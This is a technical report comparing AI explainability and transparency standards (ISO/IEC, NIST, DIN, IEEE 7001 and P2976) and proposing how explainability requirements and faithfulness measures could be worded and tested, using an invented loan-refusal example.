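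An applicant with three missed payments, a debt ratio of 45%, eight months in her job and an income of €30,000 gets 36 + 20 − 0 − 6 = 50 points. If she can show that the bank recorded one missed payment by mistake, her total falls to 38 and she passes. She can work this out by hand, and the reasons she finds are the ones the system used.

Phillips and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether simple models make more mistakes. Some describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases an interpretable model loses no accuracy.

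**Architecture- and task-driven methods** build explanation into how a system works. In multi-step processing, for example, the company could split the credit model into parts. One part uses income and debt ratio to estimate whether the applicant can afford the loan, another uses missed payments and years in the job to estimate how reliably she pays, and a final step combines the two results. A loan officer who sees low risk for affordability but high risk for reliability knows to check the payment records, even if both parts are opaque.

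ISO/IEC also place "rationale generation as auxiliary output" in this family, meaning that the system produces reasons along with its decision. These reasons may not be rationales as ISO/IEC define the term, because a rationale must identify something that affected the decision. A system trained to write convincing reasons could just as easily produce justifications, and a reader could not tell the difference from the text alone.

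### How explanations can mislead

Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers concerns and limitations. The contents list of the March 2025 draft groups them under human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and how a system communicates its explanations.

The biases include confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence for what one already believes. A loan officer who distrusts people who change jobs often might notice "eight months in current job" among the applicant's inputs and feel vindicated, although it added only 0.01 to the score. The officer might also over-interpret the attribution, concluding that missed payments cause people to default when the model has found only that the two tend to occur together.

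Excessive persuasion can keep people from objecting. A confident, well-written letter could lead the loan applicant to accept a refusal based on a recording error. The draft covers how persuasion interacts with a person's expertise under a separate heading. Expertise probably matters in the loan case. A statistician might question a figure that impresses an applicant, but might also trust a familiar kind of chart too readily.

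Security and privacy concerns are reasons to limit disclosure. An example-based explanation that showed the applicant a similar borrower could reveal that person's finances. Detailed reasons can also help people cheat by showing them which figure to misstate. Phillips and colleagues point out that many explanations combined could expose a company's intellectual property, even if each one reveals little about the system. A competitor could submit hundreds of invented applications and use the reasons given to reconstruct the model.

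Information overload is another limit. If the bank added warnings and figures to its letter to address all these dangers, the applicant might stop reading.

### A guide to methods, without a pass mark

ISO/IEC TS 6254 "describes approaches and methods" and "provides guidance" on which ones suit which objectives, although a technical specification may also contain requirements. ISO/IEC call the list of approaches non-exhaustive and offer it to stakeholders who have to comply with regulations. They define behavioural accuracy (how well an explanation leads people to expect the system's actual decisions) and simulatability (whether people can work out the output in their heads), but these definitions do not set thresholds for either.

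A software company could therefore follow TS 6254 carefully, document its audience, choose feature attribution and still produce letters that most applicants misunderstand. An assessor could check whether the company had considered its audience, but could not use TS 6254 to decide whether a letter that 60% of readers understand is good enough.

One document for every kind of AI probably could not have set such a figure, because a doctor about to overrule a diagnosis needs a more accurate explanation than a customer puzzled by a film recommendation. The shared vocabulary is still useful. The bank's contract with the software company could require a local rationale in text form for every refusal, and both sides could look up what most of those terms mean.

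### NIST's four principles

In a report for NIST four years before TS 6254 appeared, Phillips and colleagues proposed four principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. They accepted that some AI systems may not need explanations.

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand the explanation.
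- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The letter about the applicant's eight months in her job satisfies NIST's first principle, explanation, and satisfies the second, meaningfulness, if she understands it. It fails the third, explanation accuracy. Under TS 6254, the letter contains an explanation, and an assessor would also have to ask whether it expresses a rationale. The problem is easier to see with NIST's principles because a separate principle covers accuracy.

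Phillips and colleagues also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The model may be right that the applicant would default, even if the bank gives her a false reason. The bank could also accurately explain a bad decision, such as a refusal based on a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Predicting defaults accurately is therefore not evidence that the bank's explanations are correct.

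NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* does not require every explanation to be fully detailed. It gives the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters issued the warning but gets people to act quickly. An engineer debugging a system needs far more detail. The paper therefore allows flexible measures of an explanation's accuracy, which is sensible but leaves an assessor without a fixed test.

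The principle of knowledge limits has no counterpart among the definitions in TS 6254. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a system that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the system should report that it found no bird. If a picture is too blurred, the system should report that instead of guessing. A credit model that follows this principle would return no score for an applicant whose history is too short to judge. The applicant would then learn that the model could not assess her, which is more useful than a detailed explanation of an unreliable score.

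The report is agency guidance, so a company cannot fail an audit against it unless a contract or another document makes its principles binding. Phillips and colleagues describe the principles as a roadmap for future measurement.

### The German and IEEE guides

*DIN SPEC 92001-3*, a guide published by DIN (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023), describes explainability as the ability to understand how AI makes decisions. The guide is meant to provide a basis for writing specific requirements, but it "is not a requirements specification" itself, according to its scope as reproduced by the AI Standards Hub.

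The guide starts from opacity and lists three sources of it: technical illiteracy, intentional obfuscation and system complexity (DIN, 2023). Each calls for a different remedy in the loan case. The bank should write a clearer letter if the applicant cannot read a chart, and it may need a better contract if the software company keeps the model secret. Feature attribution helps mainly with complexity, so buying an explanation tool may not help a company whose opacity has another source.

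ISO/IEC also distinguish two meanings of "black box". Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a closed box, while an opaque box has no structure that people can readily understand. A secret points table is closed, but people could easily understand it if they saw it. A large neural network remains opaque even when its developer has published every parameter.

DIN also says that whether people need an explanation depends on the system's reliability and the stakes. It lists qualities of a good explanation, including fidelity, stability, psychological appropriateness and completeness. A method lacks stability if, for example, it gives entirely different reasons to two applicants with almost identical figures, who would then have grounds to doubt it. The last part sets out a process called explainability by design, in which a company analyses the requirements, designs the explanations and then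 validates them.

IEEE approved IEEE 2894, its *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2024. The guide covers the definition of explainable AI, the types of methods and where each applies, and how to evaluate them, according to IEEE (2024). Its abstract describes "measurable solutions" for evaluating accuracy, privacy and security, which goes further towards measurement than the scope of TS 6254. But IEEE uses "guide" for documents that suggest alternatives, so even a precise measure in this one would not require a company to reach a particular result.

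### Transparency in ISO/IEC 12792

ISO/IEC 12792 is a full International Standard on transparency, published in November 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard without changing the text. It classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system at four levels: its social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets (ISO/IEC, 2025).

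For the credit model, the context level could include consumers' needs. The system level would cover the model's intended purpose and limitations, the model level would cover the type of technology and the inputs, and the dataset level would cover the past loans it learned from. None of the headings concerns the reasons for an individual decision, so the applicant would still not know why she scored 0.62 even if the bank completed every entry.

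The structure is modular, so a bank that buys its software could write its own account of how it uses the system and refer to the software company's documentation for the model.

ISO/IEC also accept that some information should stay private, such as proprietary source code. They let organisations weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure to decide how much transparency a use needs. This is reasonable for a classification, but it leaves the decision with organisations that might prefer to disclose less.

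ISO and IEC's general AI vocabulary, on which ISO/IEC 12792 relies, describes transparency as meaning that appropriate information is made available to the relevant stakeholders. ISO/IEC TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated". The change matters because a bank that put its model documentation on an obscure web page would have made it available, but would struggle to argue that it had communicated anything to the applicant.

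Germany's newer document on transparency, DIN SPEC 91528 of August 2026, is more practical. It is organised around eight guiding questions, including what information to provide, why, to whom and at which stage, and applies them to Article 13 of the AI Act as a worked example.

### The definitions side by side

| Document | What it defines or describes | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Explainability: a property that lets people comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | A given human audience, which the user of the document has to choose | Technical specification, worded as guidance |
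| ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) | Transparency: appropriate information about the system is available | Relevant stakeholders | International Standard, a classification |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023) | Explainability: the ability to understand how AI makes decisions | People who develop, provide, use or evaluate the system | Guide |
| IEEE 2894 (2024) | Explainable AI: a field that aims to make AI results more understandable | Humans in general | Guide |
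| NISTIR 8312 (2021) | Explanation: evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or process | The intended recipient | Agency report |

The standards differ more in their audiences than in their definitions. An explanation that satisfied a developer could meet the definition in TS 6254 if the company had chosen developers as its audience. The applicant has to fit one of the German guide's four activities, none of which describes her situation well. NIST's principle of meaningfulness helps her only if the bank intends the explanation for her.

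### Attempts to write requirements

Two other documents come closer to setting requirements. The first is ETSI's technical specification on transparency and explicability, TS 104 224. Its contents list includes a "general requirement" on performance, a clause on precision and recall metrics, and a normative annex. Precision and recall normally measure how often a system's decisions are right. A credit model could score well on both while the bank gave applicants false reasons for its decisions, so an assessor also needs other measures to check explanations.

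IEEE's *P2976 XAI* is a more ambitious project. According to the working group's page, the standard would set mandatory and optional requirements for an AI system "to be recognized as explainable" and would separate partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones. The working group will have to decide where to draw that line, including whether a model that comes with feature attributions but no readable structure counts as only partially explainable.

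## How can an explainability requirement be worded so that an assessor can check it?

A clause on explainability can require a document that states certain facts (disclosure), a procedure that the provider follows (process), a function that the system performs on request (capability), or a test result that passes a threshold (measured performance). An assessor needs different evidence for each. A company can formally satisfy any of these requirements while an applicant it refused learns nothing useful, so the wording matters as much as the type of requirement chosen.

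### Four kinds of requirement

A disclosure requirement is the easiest kind to check. Suppose a clause for a lending model reads, "The instructions shall state the model's inputs and its error rate." The assessor needs only a copy of the instructions. ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies transparency information, offers headings for a fuller list. Assessors will rarely disagree about whether the instructions give an error rate, but they may well disagree about whether "12%" is enough or whether the company must also state which loans it tested. The instructions can also meet the clause without serving its purpose, for example if the error rate is on page 140 and no loan officer reads it.

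A process clause might read, "The provider shall identify the audiences for its explanations and justify its choice of method." The evidence is a record of that work, which a company could organize under the headings of ISO/IEC TS 6254. This kind of clause suits a field where methods are still changing, because it does not tie anyone to a technique. But assessors must judge how good the reasons are, and they may disagree. One might accept "our developers know this method well", while another might object that this has nothing to do with what applicants need. A consultant could also write the whole record after the developers have finished, leaving the letters to applicants unchanged.

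An assessor checks a capability by trying it. If the clause requires the system to show how much each input contributed to a score, the assessor picks a past refusal and asks for the figures. When assessors disagree, it is because they tested under different conditions. One who tries ten recent refusals may pass a system that fails when a colleague asks about a score from before the last retraining. A system can also pass the test while giving wrong explanations, since one that listed "missed payments" for everyone would still show a reason on request.

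A requirement based on measured performance comes closest to testing whether an explanation serves its purpose. A clause could require that at least 80% of readers identify the main reason for a refusal from the letter, with a test report as evidence. Assessors who choose different readers or questions will get different results. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) warns that a single question such as "Is the robot transparent?" yields inconsistent data because people may interpret the word differently. Results also vary by chance. If exactly 80% of all potential readers would understand the letter, an assessor who tests 200 of them has only about an even chance of finding a pass. A company can also pass by naming one simple reason in every letter, whether or not it was the main one.

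### How IEEE 7001 defines transparency and explainability

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the fullest attempt in this area to write checkable requirements. Work on it was authorised in December 2016, and IEEE's board approved it in December 2021 (IEEE, 2022). It is free to download. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the draft a few months before approval. Alan Winfield chaired the working group.

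The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" excludes anything false or deceptive. The letter that gave the applicant's eight months in her job as the reason for the refusal would be hard to defend under this definition.

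IEEE 7001 defines explainability more narrowly than transparency, as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A chart that only developers can read could therefore contribute to transparency under IEEE 7001, but not to explainability. In TS 6254, the audience for an explanation can be anyone, so a contract that cites both documents needs to specify which meaning applies.

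The standard sets separate requirements for two non-expert groups (users and the general public, including bystanders) and three expert groups (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses). *IEEE's How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the last group more broadly, as expert advisers in litigation or administrative actions.

The standard covers credit scoring, where the loan officer uses the model, but it has no separate group for an applicant who is refused credit. If an assessor counts the applicant as a user, she could benefit from the requirements on answering "why" questions. As a member of the public, she would get much less, because the lower levels for that group cover whether the system identifies itself as a machine and what data it collects. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment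 catalogue, avoids this problem by grouping "users and affected persons" together and treating experts separately.

### The levels and the test for each

For each group, the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Each level is defined as a requirement, and the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably meets it. The working group chose five levels as a compromise between fine detail and visible differences between levels.

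The table paraphrases two sets of levels from Winfield and colleagues, who abridged them and limited them to robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different situations | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
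| 3 | An answer, on screen or in speech, when the user asks why the robot just did something | The same log in an established format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer when the user asks what the robot would do in some situation | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No definition | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 2 and 3. The levels for end users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer the visual guide instead of the manual. For the credit model, level 3 for users might be a button that explains the score of 0.62, and level 4 might be a tool that shows what the score would be with a lower debt ratio.

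Most of the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe require disclosure or a capability. Some of the levels for lawyers require a process, such as an ethical risk assessment. None requires measured performance, so a robot can reach level 3 for users even if most of them don't understand its answers.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A credit model with a manual for loan officers and nothing else would therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and want companies to report the level for each group.

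### A toy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The working group intended the levels for assessing existing systems and for specifying what new ones will need. Winfield and colleagues give an invented example of each use.

RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that an accident would be nearly impossible to investigate without a data log, so the example assumes that the designers have added one. For each group, the assessor then notes the evidence for each level. For users, the parents' manual meets level 1 and an online visual guide meets level 2. For the public, the bear meets level 1 by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes up.

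nextVac is a company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. It visits these places, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and writes down the level it needs for each group before it designs the product. It then puts the design through an ethical risk assessment and repeats the process until the specification is feasible and deals with the risks.

| Group | RoboTED: level the assessor finds | nextVac: level the company requires |
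|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It does not log the reasons for decisions because the robot does not learn. A bank could use the same method when it buys a credit model, and a supplier that wanted to leave out the "why" function would have to argue that loan officers don't need it.

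The bear example shows the limits of a present-or-absent test. The bear's manual warns parents that children may come to believe the bear cares for them. The assessor has to check that the manual contains this warning, but not whether parents read it or whether children are still deceived.

### Setting levels beyond current practice

The working group made only level 1 easy to reach and the higher levels progressively harder, some of which depended on continuing research. It chose this over levels that most well-designed systems of 2021 would pass, partly because AI was advancing quickly and the standard would have to last. Like the other standards in the IEEE series on ethics, this one was meant to change practice.

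The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's research service, examined this choice when it compared an October 2021 draft with the proposed AI Act. Two experts reviewed the draft independently, then agreed on a common view. They praised the levels as well defined and testable, but found terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" too imprecise for uniform assessment. They also thought it unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically, and doubted that the experimental methods behind some of those levels were ready for harmonised standards.

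The reviewers scored the draft from 0 to 1 on how fully it covered each article. It got 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. One reason for the low transparency score is that the article on transparency mostly lists what instructions for use must contain, while IEEE 7001 is mainly about explaining what a system does.

How demanding a requirement should be depends on what happens to providers that don't meet it. Demanding levels do little harm in a voluntary scale, because a company can claim level 2 and stop there. They would do more harm in a harmonised standard with a single pass mark, because a provider might have to either fail or pretend to comply.

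Advances in technology have also changed how hard the levels are to meet. In 2021, a robot that could answer "Why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art. A language model can now easily produce an answer, but it may not be true. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which includes a comparison with IEEE 7001, therefore asks about "veracity", meaning how a system derives its explanations and how anyone can know that they match the actual reason. It also drops the stakeholder groups because, it argues, they are not clearly distinct. Without them, assessors would not have to decide which group a loan applicant belongs to, but a buyer could not set different levels for the applicant and the loan officer.

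### Has anyone used IEEE 7001?

There is little public evidence that the standard has been used. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports a human-robot interaction (HRI) experiment in which researchers followed the standard to make a service robot more transparent. The robot gave more and better information and supported it with gestures, and there were signs in the room. The standard was therefore a useful design guide in a laboratory, but the experiment did not assess a product on sale.

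*OECD's Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the standard but no use cases for it. This is weak evidence of disuse, because the catalogue relies on users to submit their experiences, and companies may assess their systems privately. The planned follow-on standards are a better indicator. Winfield and colleagues wanted the standard's success to be judged partly by whether versions for particular fields followed, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, but IEEE lists no further projects or standards from the working group.

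There has been some progress on accident logs. Level 3 for investigators requires an established log format, and in 2021 none existed for robots in general. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) mentions an open draft specification for an "ethical black box", a recorder for social robots similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

### The requirements proposed in 2026

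*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) starts from the definition of an explanation and derives what a system needs to provide one. It initially defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal.

A drafter can specify each part of this definition for a particular system. In the loan case, the representative might be an adult with no training in finance, and the thing to understand is the score of 0.62. The context is a letter she reads at home, and her goal is to decide whether to contest the refusal. The definition also allows the explaining system to be separate from the system it explains. In the researchers' example, a phone app tells a man that his coffee machine did not make the coffee he ordered because it was cleaning itself. Similarly, a bank could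 buy its credit model from one company and its letter-writing software from another.

They propose an overall requirement, R0, and nine others.

| Requirement | What it calls for | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Explainability | A system that is explainable to a target group in a given context | must |
| R1 Producibility | A means of producing explanations | must |
| R2 Understandability | Information that helps any representative of the group understand | must |
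| R3 Presentation | A form that the group can comprehend | must |
| R4 Content | Content that the group can interpret | must |
| R5 Correctness | Explanations that follow from provably correct models of the system and its context | must |
| R6 Goodness | Explanations that are correct and measurably help | must |
| R7 Timing | The ability to explain before, during or after an event | should |
| R8 Scope | The ability to explain one case or general behaviour | should |
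| R9 Modelability | The possibility of modelling the recipient, the context, the system and the explanation | should |

Under Leue and colleagues' definition, information counts as an explanation only if it is "provably correct" and "measurably contributes" to understanding. A false but convincing letter would therefore not count as an explanation, even a bad one.

An assessor could not apply the list as it stands. R5 requires correctness and derives it from models, while R9 only recommends that such models be possible. Leue and colleagues say that a completely correct model of the context is a problem, because models simplify. A bank can calculate exactly how its model treats four inputs, but it can hardly prove that a model of why people fail to repay is correct. The word "measurably" also sets no minimum, so a letter that raised the share of readers who understood the refusal from 60%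 to 61% might qualify if the test was large enough to detect the difference.

The supporting evidence is two invented traffic scenarios. In one, a traffic management system tells a passenger why her autonomous car is changing route. In the other, an ambulance driver asks how to cross a junction and gets a route, with live images so he can check it. The scenarios illustrate the requirements but do not test them on people or a working system. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that their case study is small and their list incomplete, and offer their terminology as a starting point for standards.

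### IEEE P2976 and the label "explainable"

IEEE P2976, the planned standard on when a system counts as explainable, has moved slowly. *IEEE's Standard for XAI* (2021) originally authorised the work on explainable AI (XAI) in February 2021, and that authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2025. *AI Standards Hub's Standard for XAI* gives the purpose at that time as interoperability, meaning that developers could move AI systems from one design environment to another. The Hub still listed the project as pre-draft in July 2024.

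In October 2025 an IEEE committee recommended extending the project to 31 December 2027 and changing its title, according to *IEEE's New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025). IEEE approved the modified project on 4 November. *IEEE's Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* shows the new title. The project now concentrates on requirements and classification, and its scope no longer includes the file format that IEEE had planned for exchanging systems. It remains active, though the working group's IEEE calendar showed no upcoming events in late April 2026.

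A system that is explainable to one audience may not be explainable to another, so a single label would be imprecise, though convenient for buyers. If the label depended only on the type of model, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) with ten thousand branches could qualify even though nobody could follow the whole tree. The working group could avoid this by specifying an audience for each class, as IEEE 7001 does for its levels.

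### Why one threshold cannot serve every sector

A horizontal standard applies to AI in every sector, so any number it sets has to suit credit scoring as well as medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai argue that no performance number can suit every sector, because each tolerates different errors. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool for doctors.

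Researchers judge explanations by several attributes, including faithfulness, stability and the computation they require, rather than by a single score. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* that mobile network operators need explanations that refer to radio concepts such as channel quality and can be computed without delaying a real-time system. A borrower who has been refused a loan can wait a day for the bank's letter but needs it in plain language. An assessor therefore needs different tests for the two cases, such as a strict time limit for the network and a reading test for the bank's letters.

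Bisconti and Galisai propose that the horizontal standard define the test methods and the form of the evidence, and leave "hooks" where a sector profile can insert its own targets. In their medical example, a profile for triage tools refers to the general tests and adds minimum rates for correctly detecting sick patients and correctly clearing healthy ones. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits.

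For explanations, the horizontal clause might require a provider to test whether the intended readers can identify the main reason for a decision, and to report the percentage who can. A profile for consumer credit would then define the readers as adults without financial training and set the minimum at, say, 80%. Its writers could draw on a paper on AI in finance by the French financial supervisor ACPR (2020). The paper distinguishes four levels of explanation, starting with observation and justification, and links the need for explanation to its purpose, such as informing a customer, keeping human decisions consistent or validating a model.

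This arrangement complicates assessment. A provider has to assemble evidence for both documents, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking. Someone also has to write the profile, and the missing offshoots of IEEE 7001 suggest that this does not happen automatically. A committee on credit would probably consist largely of lenders, who would be setting the threshold they have to meet. Until a profile exists, the horizontal standard could at least require providers to choose a threshold before testing, publish it and give their reasons.

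### Four clauses for the loan model

The four clauses below could replace "The model shall be sufficiently explainable". They are illustrations with invented figures, and no standards body has proposed them.

1. **Disclosure.** Before the bank first uses the model, and after each retraining, the provider shall give loan officers a document of at most two pages. It shall state the model's inputs, what the score estimates, how often the model misclassified past loans, and for which applicants the score is unreliable. *Evidence: the document and proof of its delivery date.*
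2. **Process.** Before release, the provider shall record what refused applicants and loan officers each need to do with an explanation, which methods it compared and why it chose one. It shall show sample explanations to at least 20 people from each group before it chooses. *Evidence: the dated record, the participants' comments and the provider's response to them.*
3. **Capability.** Within one minute of a loan officer's request, the system shall show the inputs, the model version and each input's contribution for any score from the past five years. It shall also recalculate the score when the officer changes an input. *Evidence: the system does this for 50 refusals that the assessor picks at random, and reproduces each original score.*
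4. **Measured performance.** With every refusal, the system shall produce a letter that tells the applicant which input raised her score most. In at least 95% of a random sample of 500 refusals, replacing that input with the average applicant's value shall lower the score more than replacing any other input. At least 80% of 200 adults without training in lending or statistics shall identify the input correctly from the letter. *Evidence: reports of both tests, no more than 12 months old.*

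The random sample in the third clause stops the provider from preparing a few good examples. The page limit in the first clause makes it harder to hide the error rate in a long document. Participants' comments are harder to invent afterwards than a list of reasons.

The fourth clause needs two tests because a useless letter could pass either one alone. A letter that gave the applicant's short time in the job as the reason might be clear to every reader, but it would count against the bank's system in the test on the model, because replacing her missed payments with the average lowers the score much further, to 0.38. A letter that cited missed payments in language only a statistician could follow would fail the test with readers.

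A stricter test would require people to use the explanation. *FCA's Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an experiment in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, scored participants on how many of five credit profiles they judged correctly. Some of the errors they had to catch came from wrong input data. A standards profile for consumer credit could include a similar task to check whether applicants notice a payment the bank has wrongly recorded as missed.

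Even a letter that passes both tests could leave out the applicant's debt ratio, which she can still reduce. Replacing her ratio with the average would lower her score to 0.48, under the limit. If the drafters want the letter to tell her this, they have to add that requirement to the clause.

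## How can an assessor measure whether an explanation is good enough?

A clause that sets a threshold, such as for the share of refusal letters that name the right input, needs a measure that gives different assessors the same result. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counts 362 papers that introduce or adapt measures that need no human participants. Some of these measures show whether an explanation predicts the model's decisions or reflects what drove them. Others show whether the explanation stays the same when little has changed. Tests with people can show whether readers understand an explanation and make better decisions with it. The results often conflict. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 has only about two pages on evaluating the component that provides explanations.

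### Behavioural accuracy

Behavioural accuracy is the easiest measure to calculate. For each case in a sample, the assessor works out which decision the explanation leads one to expect and compares it with the model's:

behavioural accuracy = matching decisions ÷ all decisions tested

Suppose the software company summarises its loan model with a simple rule that fails applicants who have missed two or more payments and have a debt ratio above 40%. On 1,000 past applications, the rule gives the same result as the model 930 times, so its behavioural accuracy is 93%. However, it matches the model for only 140 (70%) of the 200 applicants with scores nearest the limit of 0.50, compared with 790 (almost 99%) of the other 800.

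The average hides the rule's weakness near the limit because easy cases outnumber hard ones. People near the limit benefit most from an accurate rule, since a small change or a corrected error could get them the loan. An average can also make a worthless explanation look accurate. If the bank approves 90% of applicants, the rule that it approves everyone is right 90% of the time. A standard should therefore require separate accuracy figures for refusals and for cases near the limit.

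An assessor can test letters to individuals in a similar way. If the bank writes that the applicant would have passed with a debt ratio of 35%, the assessor enters 35%, reruns the model and sees whether the score falls to the limit or below. Doing this for 500 letters takes little effort and gives the share of such statements that are true, a result that is hard to dispute.

Behavioural accuracy does not measure whether an explanation identifies the inputs a model relies on. For example, if people who recently changed jobs also tend to miss payments, a rule about years in the job could predict many refusals by a model that hardly uses that input.

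### Faithfulness and changed inputs

An assessor can find out what drove a decision by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes. Suppose the company has retrained the loan model. The refused applicant still scores 0.62, but a typical applicant now scores 0.20, and the company's software divides the difference among the four inputs. The last column shows the refused applicant's score when the assessor sets one input to its typical value and keeps the other three unchanged.

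| Input | Share of the score | Score after replacing this input |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.22 | 0.41 |
| Debt ratio | +0.15 | 0.48 |
| Years in the job | +0.08 | 0.54 |
| Income | −0.03 | 0.65 |

The shares correctly add up to 0.62 (0.20 + 0.22 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.03). But replacing her missed payments lowers the score by 0.21, not the 0.22 the software attributed to them.

Neither figure is wrong. The shares are Shapley values, so they are averages over every order of the inputs. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula:

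φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, d is the number of inputs, S is a group of other inputs that have already switched from typical values to hers, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have switched. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, switch before input i. The second is the change in the score when input i switches, and the sum covers every possible group S.

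In the retrained model, missed payments add 0.23 to the score when the debt ratio is typical and 0.21 when it is as high as hers. The explanation gives the average, 0.22, because the debt ratio switches to her value before missed payments do in half of the orders. The assessor's test keeps her debt ratio high, so it finds 0.21. The two figures differ because the effect of missed payments depends on the debt ratio, so an assessor who required them to match would fail a correct calculation.

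Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what they substitute for an input that has not switched, such as a fixed value or values drawn from other people in the data. An assessor has to use the company's version or explain why another is better.

### Measures that contradict each other

Infidelity turns these comparisons into one number. It is the average squared gap between the drop in the score that an explanation predicts and the drop that occurs:

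infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

A lower score is better. Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities but measures how closely they move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The next table shows both measures for the four single replacements. It compares the company's explanation with one that doubles every share and one that swaps the shares of missed payments and years in the job.

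| Explanation | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Years in the job | Income | Infidelity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | +0.44 | +0.30 | +0.16 | −0.06 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Swapped | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.22 | −0.03 | 0.009 | 0.44 |

Of the two altered explanations, the swapped one has the better infidelity score, although it names the wrong main reason. The doubled one has a perfect correlation, but its shares add up to an impossible score of 1.04. An applicant who reads only the main reason would be better off with the doubled version, but it would mislead an engineer who needs the size of each effect.

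Two other measures, which researchers designed for text, test a short list of reasons:

comprehensiveness = original score − score after replacing the named inputs

sufficiency = original score − score after replacing all the other inputs

A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a letter names only missed payments. Without them, the applicant would have scored 0.41 and passed, so comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. If she keeps her missed payments and everything else is typical, she scores 0.43 and also passes, so sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.43 = 0.19. The sentence "We refused you because of your missed payments" is therefore true only in the sense that the refusal depended on them, because they were not enough for a refusal on their own.

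Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that better measurement won't fix this, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. They rebuild eight measures from three choices: which input changes to test, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

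Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. They show that this amounts to choosing the notice with the highest score on a form of faithfulness correlation, and find that the rules and purposes of such notices justify only some of the choices behind it. A clause that reads "The explanation shall be faithful" is about as vague as "The model shall be explainable" unless it also specifies all three choices.

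Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) also found this conflict in a large experiment. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, they applied 20 measures to 17 explanation methods for images and three-dimensional data, in 7,560 combinations. They checked whether measures of the same quality, such as faithfulness, ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. The measures did so in a large majority of cases for three methods, but only about 27% of the time for four others. Klein and colleagues compared ranks because the raw scores had no meaning of their own. This is a problem for standards, because a bank could learn nothing from an infidelity limit of, say, 0.01 about the explanations its applicants receive.

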